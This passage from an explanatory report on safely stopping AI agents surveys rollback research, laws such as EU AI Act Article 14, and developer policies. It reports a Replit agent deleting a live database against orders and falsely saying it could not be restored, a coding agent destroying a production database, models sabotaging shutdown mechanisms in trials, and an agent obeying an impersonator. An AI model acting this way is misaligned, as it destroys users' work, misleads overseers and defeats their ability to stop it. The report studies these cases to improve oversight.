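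Atomix had less of an advantage in ordinary recovery. In a simulated shop where 30% of calls failed, it completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while checkpoint replay completed 16 and the other methods at most two. The main benefit of Atomix is therefore that it delays irreversible actions, which gives an operator time to halt the task.

This protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Atomix also has to release two irreversible actions one after the other, so if the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, the task remains half done. The researchers point out that no software above the level of the tools can prevent this, because the bank and the mail server would have to support a shared commit.

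### Lists of compensations

Another approach gives agents a list of compensations, as in a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built by the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart. In this system, ordinary software logs every tool call. If a call fails, the software retries it, then uses a model to help find an alternative. If neither works, the software runs the compensations in reverse order and tells the agent what it has undone.

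The developers compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written recovery instructions, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans its compensations in advance. When the task description mentioned the possible failures, even the ordinary agent succeeded in all 15 planning runs. The developers then added three tasks with unannounced failures: a temporary machine breakdown, a permanent one, and a group booking in which the third flight always failed. They ran each method three times on each task with each model.

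| Method | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Separate recovery software made a large difference with the weaker model, but written instructions did equally well with the stronger one. No method using GPT-5.4 managed the group booking, the only one of the three tasks that required cancelling two successful actions. Nine attempts are too few for a firm ranking, and the developers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before running it.

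RAC was also less independent of the model than its design suggests. Developers can write the list of compensations, but in most of these tests a model chose them. If RAC finds no compensation for an action, it treats the action as having no lasting effect. That is reasonable for printing text on a screen but wrong for sending an email. Cordon is more cautious and rejects tools whose effects it can't determine, or records them as outside its protection. Toolmakers could largely solve this problem by labelling every action as harmless, reversible or irreversible.

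Too much compensation is another risk. In the task with the permanent breakdown, the developers removed SagaLLM's limits, and it made ten new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped, though a real airline would probably have blocked the account long before then.

### Agent transactions at Tsinghua University

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea of a database transaction to an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The paper's agent, ACID-Agent, analyses data in cycles. In each cycle, it explores the files without changing them, runs a piece of analysis and checks the result. If the check succeeds, the agent adds the result to a permanent workspace. Otherwise, it discards the step from both its files and its memory and retries up to twice.

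The check looks for errors when the code runs and has a language model review the work. It also uses a small second model to measure whether the evidence from the files makes the agent's choices more likely. If the evidence makes little difference, the agent may have guessed, so it repeats the step.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 64.0% when both used the same Qwen model. With the stronger GLM-5.2 model, the scores were 77.4% and 74.2%, and ACID-Agent cost about five times as much per task. On a subset of the tasks, ACID-Agent's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps could affect later ones. Discarding bad intermediate work therefore seems to help, at least in data analysis.

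The end of each cycle is a good place for an operator to halt the agent, because at most one unfinished step is lost. However, the experiments measured the accuracy of the answers and did not test recovery from a halt, or compensation for a payment or message. Deleting a failed step from the agent's memory could be dangerous if that step had sent an email, because the agent would have no record of it. Actions that affect the outside world need a permanent record, even when they fail.

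### Two losses of production data

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent could only plan.

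A stop button would probably not have helped, since a deletion command can finish before anyone reads it. Lemkin had already ordered a halt, but he had only told the model, and the program could still delete data. If the program had enforced his instruction by blocking every command that changed data, the database would have been protected.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, described the second case in his newsletter in early 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers and keeps a file listing what it manages. Because that file was on his old computer, Terraform began to build a second copy of everything. Grigorev stopped it partway and asked the agent to remove the duplicates.

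While the agent was working on this, Grigorev supplied the old file. The agent decided it would be simpler to have Terraform remove everything on the list, which now included the live system. The command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later.

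After the first halt, the safe response was to hold. The duplicate servers cost some money but endangered nothing, so Grigorev had days to compare the two sets. A second halt would have helped only before the deletion command, for example through a rule requiring a person to approve any command that removes a database. Grigorev has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and reviews Terraform's plans himself.

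### Who should clean up

The best argument for letting an agent repair its own unfinished work is that it has the most information about the purpose of the task. When a group booking fails on the third flight, a list of compensations can only cancel the other two, but the agent might find the third traveller a later flight, which is probably what the customer wants. The agent can also handle situations that no programmer foresaw. *Tracking State Footprints* lists the choice between rolling back and letting the agent repair its work as an open research question.

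However, if the operator stopped the agent because its model was making bad decisions, asking the same model to clean up creates a common-cause failure, like using faulty software to lower a humanoid robot to the ground. The clean-up would also fail if an outage at the company that runs the model caused the halt. An agent can also do more damage while cleaning up than the unfinished work would have done, as happened in the DataTalks.Club case.

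*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which a separate Undo Agent records completed actions and reverses them when necessary. Recovery therefore does not depend on the agent that failed, but two agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

The time limits in the table of tasks suggest dividing the work by how much time is available. When there are only seconds or minutes, simple software should carry out a response that engineers have chosen and tested in advance. Once the task can safely wait for a day, an agent can propose a repair, and a person can approve any step that deletes data or spends money. The RAC results are consistent with this division, since better models improved the agents' own repairs but did not make them reliable.

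The clean-up program also needs its own access, because if a halt withdraws all the agent's passwords and keys, the program can't use them to cancel the hotel. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that permission to take an action should include permission to compensate for it. A company can do this without leaving the agent's access in place by giving the clean-up program separate credentials that let it cancel bookings and request refunds but not buy anything. Before it cancels a flight, the program should check whether another agent has since booked an airport transfer to match.

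## What laws and developers require when an AI system is stopped, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to control electricity and water supplies. From December 2027, Article 14(4)(e) of the Act will require that the people who oversee such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

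### What the European phrase leaves open

The Act does not define a safe state. It refers to a safe state of the AI system, whereas IEC 61511 refers to a safe state of the process. Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks and an operator stops it. The software could save its records and halt cleanly while the pump keeps adding the last dose the AI chose. A regulator would probably not accept that as safe, since the stated aim of Article 14 is to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But the article gives the supplier no guidance on how long the safe state must last, what may keep running, or the order of shutdown.

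Perez notes that the Act also doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. The supplier must build the stop, and the organisation using the system must assign people to oversee the system. A separate article requires that organisation to suspend a system it has reason to think is a risk, but doesn't repeat the wording about a safe state.

The gap matters most for AI that provides a continuous service. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, defines a safety component partly as one whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. This is close to the definition of a continuous mode function. Switching off such a component has the same effect as its failure, so the stop button is safe only if something else takes over. Article 14 of the Act does not expressly require a substitute.

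The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed Article 14. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Systems already on the market by the new dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

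Article 14 of the EU AI Act will not apply directly to machinery or aircraft. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, and aviation regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write their rules. This may work well, because machine builders already have stop categories and aviation regulators have rules for degraded modes.

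In October 2026 Perez found no definition of a safe state in any of 40 AI laws, standards and company policies. New technical standards could supply one, but they are late, and the European Union cites the delay as one reason for the amendment. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Article 14. Until a definition is published, a supplier could use the process industry's definition and write down the states, time limits and supplies, as in the sample specification for emergency cooling.

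### Four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stops into four kinds, which differ in who can stop the system and in what makes stopping difficult.

| Kind | Example | Who can stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | Nobody presses the button, or somebody presses it without cause |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Trained operators | An abrupt halt can release heat, pressure or toxic material |
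| Networked | Railway | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Stopping one train affects the trains around it |
| Distributed | AI agent | The model's developer, the user's company and the server operator can each stop a part | The other parts keep running, or the agent works around the halt |

American law already provides for operations that must be shut down in sequence. When a federal court halts a dangerous workplace operation, its order cannot bar the people needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner". The employee who notices a danger often doesn't know how to stop the plant safely. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one.

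The Lac-Mégantic disaster in Quebec shows how people can end a safe state by switching something off. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town and set too few hand brakes to hold it. The train therefore also depended on its air brakes, which a running locomotive kept supplied with air. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air slowly leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on how crews must secure a stopped train.

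An AI agent is harder to secure than a train because nobody controls all of it. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Even after someone shuts down the program's server, the program may restart elsewhere. None of the 40 documents provides for stopping an agent at several of these places at once.

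### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to find out how often anything stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents under fixed instructions. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules set in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

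Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 (80%) involved no stop. Among the other 241, the company withdrew the system in 76, a government body intervened in 58, a court in 41, and a platform or cloud provider in 34, while an automatic cut-off worked in 32.

Perez judged that in 632 of the unstopped incidents a stop would have been possible but did not exist. In 506 of these, the technology was available but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. But the technology was missing in 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm and in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems. A law that only grants authority would therefore do little for robots and agents, which also need working stop technology.

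The 80% figure includes incidents in which the harm was complete before anyone intervened, even if the company withdrew the product days later, so it is not the share of dangerous systems that keep running unchecked. The database also contains few successful stops, because a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. Many of its entries concern deepfakes and misinformation, and only 120 of the 1,213 involve agentic systems.

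The coding is also uncertain. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but so many incidents had no stop that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement, judging from the reliability score Perez reports. The models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in 60% of incidents, against about 41% by chance. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on a decision to count deepfakes as a legal problem. The high share of incidents without a stop is more reliable, because it holds among the incidents on which both models agreed.

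None of the study's main coding questions covered what condition things were in after a stop. The study is good evidence that stops are rare in reported incidents, but it can't show how often stopping itself caused harm.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

Seven of the 40 documents contain a binding duty or power to stop something: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to an AI system in operation. The other four mostly concern suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it.

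In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The recipient could have good cause if the shutdown would do more harm than the AI, but Perez found no dedicated body to settle such a dispute in an emergency. In Vietnam, developers and suppliers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also order a suspension.

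China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services come closest to covering what happens after an AI system is stopped. A company that stops its service because of a major security threat must keep the records. It must also set security requirements in advance for ending the service, and notify users before the service ends. No document in the survey sets out the order of steps in a shutdown.

The survey deliberately leaves out vehicle codes and other rules for older activities that now use AI, so it understates how much law exists on controlled stops. For example, UN Regulation 157 for automated cars specifies warnings, waiting times and braking rates in far more detail than any general AI law.

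### Counting the harm of a shutdown

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and all derivatives under their control. The bill, as quoted by Perez, would also have required them to consider the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". This was a sensible addition, but a developer may not know which hospitals or utilities rely on its model, and considering the risk would not by itself keep their services running.

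A committee amendment to the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) shows the bill's original text, which applied to critical infrastructure that AI controls in whole or in part. The operator would have needed to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have had to consider the disruption from a shutdown, and to have a plan for running the facility without AI, review it every year and test it. That is close to a fail-operational requirement, since a facility such as a power station or waterworks would keep running while people took over from the AI.

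The Montana Legislature removed duties to have a shutdown, a fallback and a test from the *Right to Compute Act* (2025) before passing it. The enacted law requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the AI. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework calls for ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system, but a Montana operator only has to consider it.

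The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from the United States and six other countries, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) as guidance for the operators of such facilities. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. In the introduction, the agencies list the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of adding AI. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the final section stresses human decision-making, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection. For equipment with no passive safe state, failsafe mechanisms have to include a backup controller.

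The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 but not enacted, would go further than SB 1047. According to Perez, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down its AI after a serious incident. The Secretary would also consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version is safe only if nothing around it has changed, as Knight Capital's experience shows.

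### What developers require

The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe when to delay or withhold a model, but Perez found nothing in them on halting a model that is already running. Anthropic had to halt two running models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. The US government barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July. Any agent halfway through a booking on Fable on the evening of 12 June would have lost its model, and only the ordinary software around it could have finished or cancelled the work.

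Developers also write rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to raise objections before starting a task instead of abandoning it partway, because unfinished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It compares this to a surgeon, who should decline an operation rather than stop in the middle of it. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to shut it down, though Claude may say it disagrees.

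Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the surgeon comparison concerns a model that decides on its own to stop, while Microsoft's rule on shutdown concerns a person who orders it to stop. If an engineer halts Claude when it has updated half the servers, Claude has good reason to warn about the other half but may not continue.

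The case is harder when a model discovers a problem midway, too late to object before starting. Suppose an agent has copied 40% of a company's customer records to a new database and then notices that anyone on the internet can read it. Finishing would expose the other 60%, but only stopping would leave the first 40% exposed. The agent should stop copying and secure the records it has already copied, which can be much less work than finishing. It should close public access if it has permission to, or alert someone who can.

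### Stopping at once or finishing first

One advantage of an immediate stop is that nobody has to judge whether the agent's reasons for continuing are good. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

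These tests were artificial, and only two of the 1,213 real incidents involved a system resisting a halt. But the tests show a weakness in any rule that lets an agent finish before stopping. If an agent resists a halt in order to complete its task, the rule permits what the agent already tends to do. Permission to finish "the current step" is also vague, since booking a trip could count as one step or five.

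The argument against an immediate stop is that it can cause harm, as at Lac-Mégantic. Some who want models to obey stop commands at once accept that risk exists. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a stop command should outrank every other goal a model has, provided that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

Anyone who can trigger a damaging stop can also use it to do harm deliberately. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. Checking who sent a command helps, but checks take time and sometimes fail. If stopping an agent does little harm, a company can safely let more people do it, just as anyone can press the emergency stop button on an escalator.

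### Ending new authority at once

One compromise is to withdraw the agent's authority immediately and leave the unfinished work to a separate procedure with a fixed list of actions and a deadline. The US order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 similarly banned new flights immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". The fuel on board limited how long they could keep flying.

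Suppose a faulty booking agent makes two wrong payments of £300 every minute. When somebody stops it, four customers have paid £250 each for tickets that the airline has not yet issued.

| Response | Wrong payments after the halt | Customers who paid but have no ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | None | Four, who are owed £1,000 |
| Let the agent continue for five minutes | £3,000 | None, if it issues the tickets |
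| Block the agent; a separate program issues the four tickets | None | None |

The third response is clearly the best here, but it depends on several conditions. One is that the list of unfinished actions must be fixed at the moment of the halt. If every open action gets five minutes and the agent can open another before the previous one ends, the stop may never finish. With a fixed list of 12 actions, the stop finishes within an hour even if the program handles them one at a time.

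The list also has to leave out any action that is itself the hazard. For example, the program can fix a customer's situation by issuing a ticket, but it would complete a theft by finishing the transfer of a stolen file. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which actions the program may complete. If an action they did not foresee comes up and there is time to wait, the safer default is to block it and call a person.

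When an AI system that controls a physical process is stopped, someone or something else has to be ready to take over. The sample specification for emergency cooling required full flow to start within six minutes. If an AI system controls the normal cooling and a conventional controller can replace it in 20 seconds, an operator can disconnect the AI at once. If a technician needs eight minutes to connect the replacement, disconnecting the AI first could cause the runaway. In that case, the company should not give the AI control of a batch until a faster backup is in place. Otherwise, an operator who no longer trusts the AI has to either leave it in control or leave the cooling without a controller.

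A peroxide store always needs refrigeration, so the procedure must end by handing the refrigeration to a conventional controller or to people who can run it. Perez similarly proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be required to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. Perez also proposes that all the companies whose cooperation a stop requires agree on a plan before deployment. That plan could contain the list, the deadline and the name of whoever takes over.

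Article 14 appears to leave room for this arrangement because it allows a procedure instead of a button. The person who starts the procedure still needs to see that it is working. On London Underground trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform. At Holland Park in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. When they saw no response and could not open the doors, about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Someone who stops an agent but still sees tickets going out may likewise cut the power to the program that is making things safe. The screen should immediately show that the agent cannot start anything new, what is still running, and when it will end.
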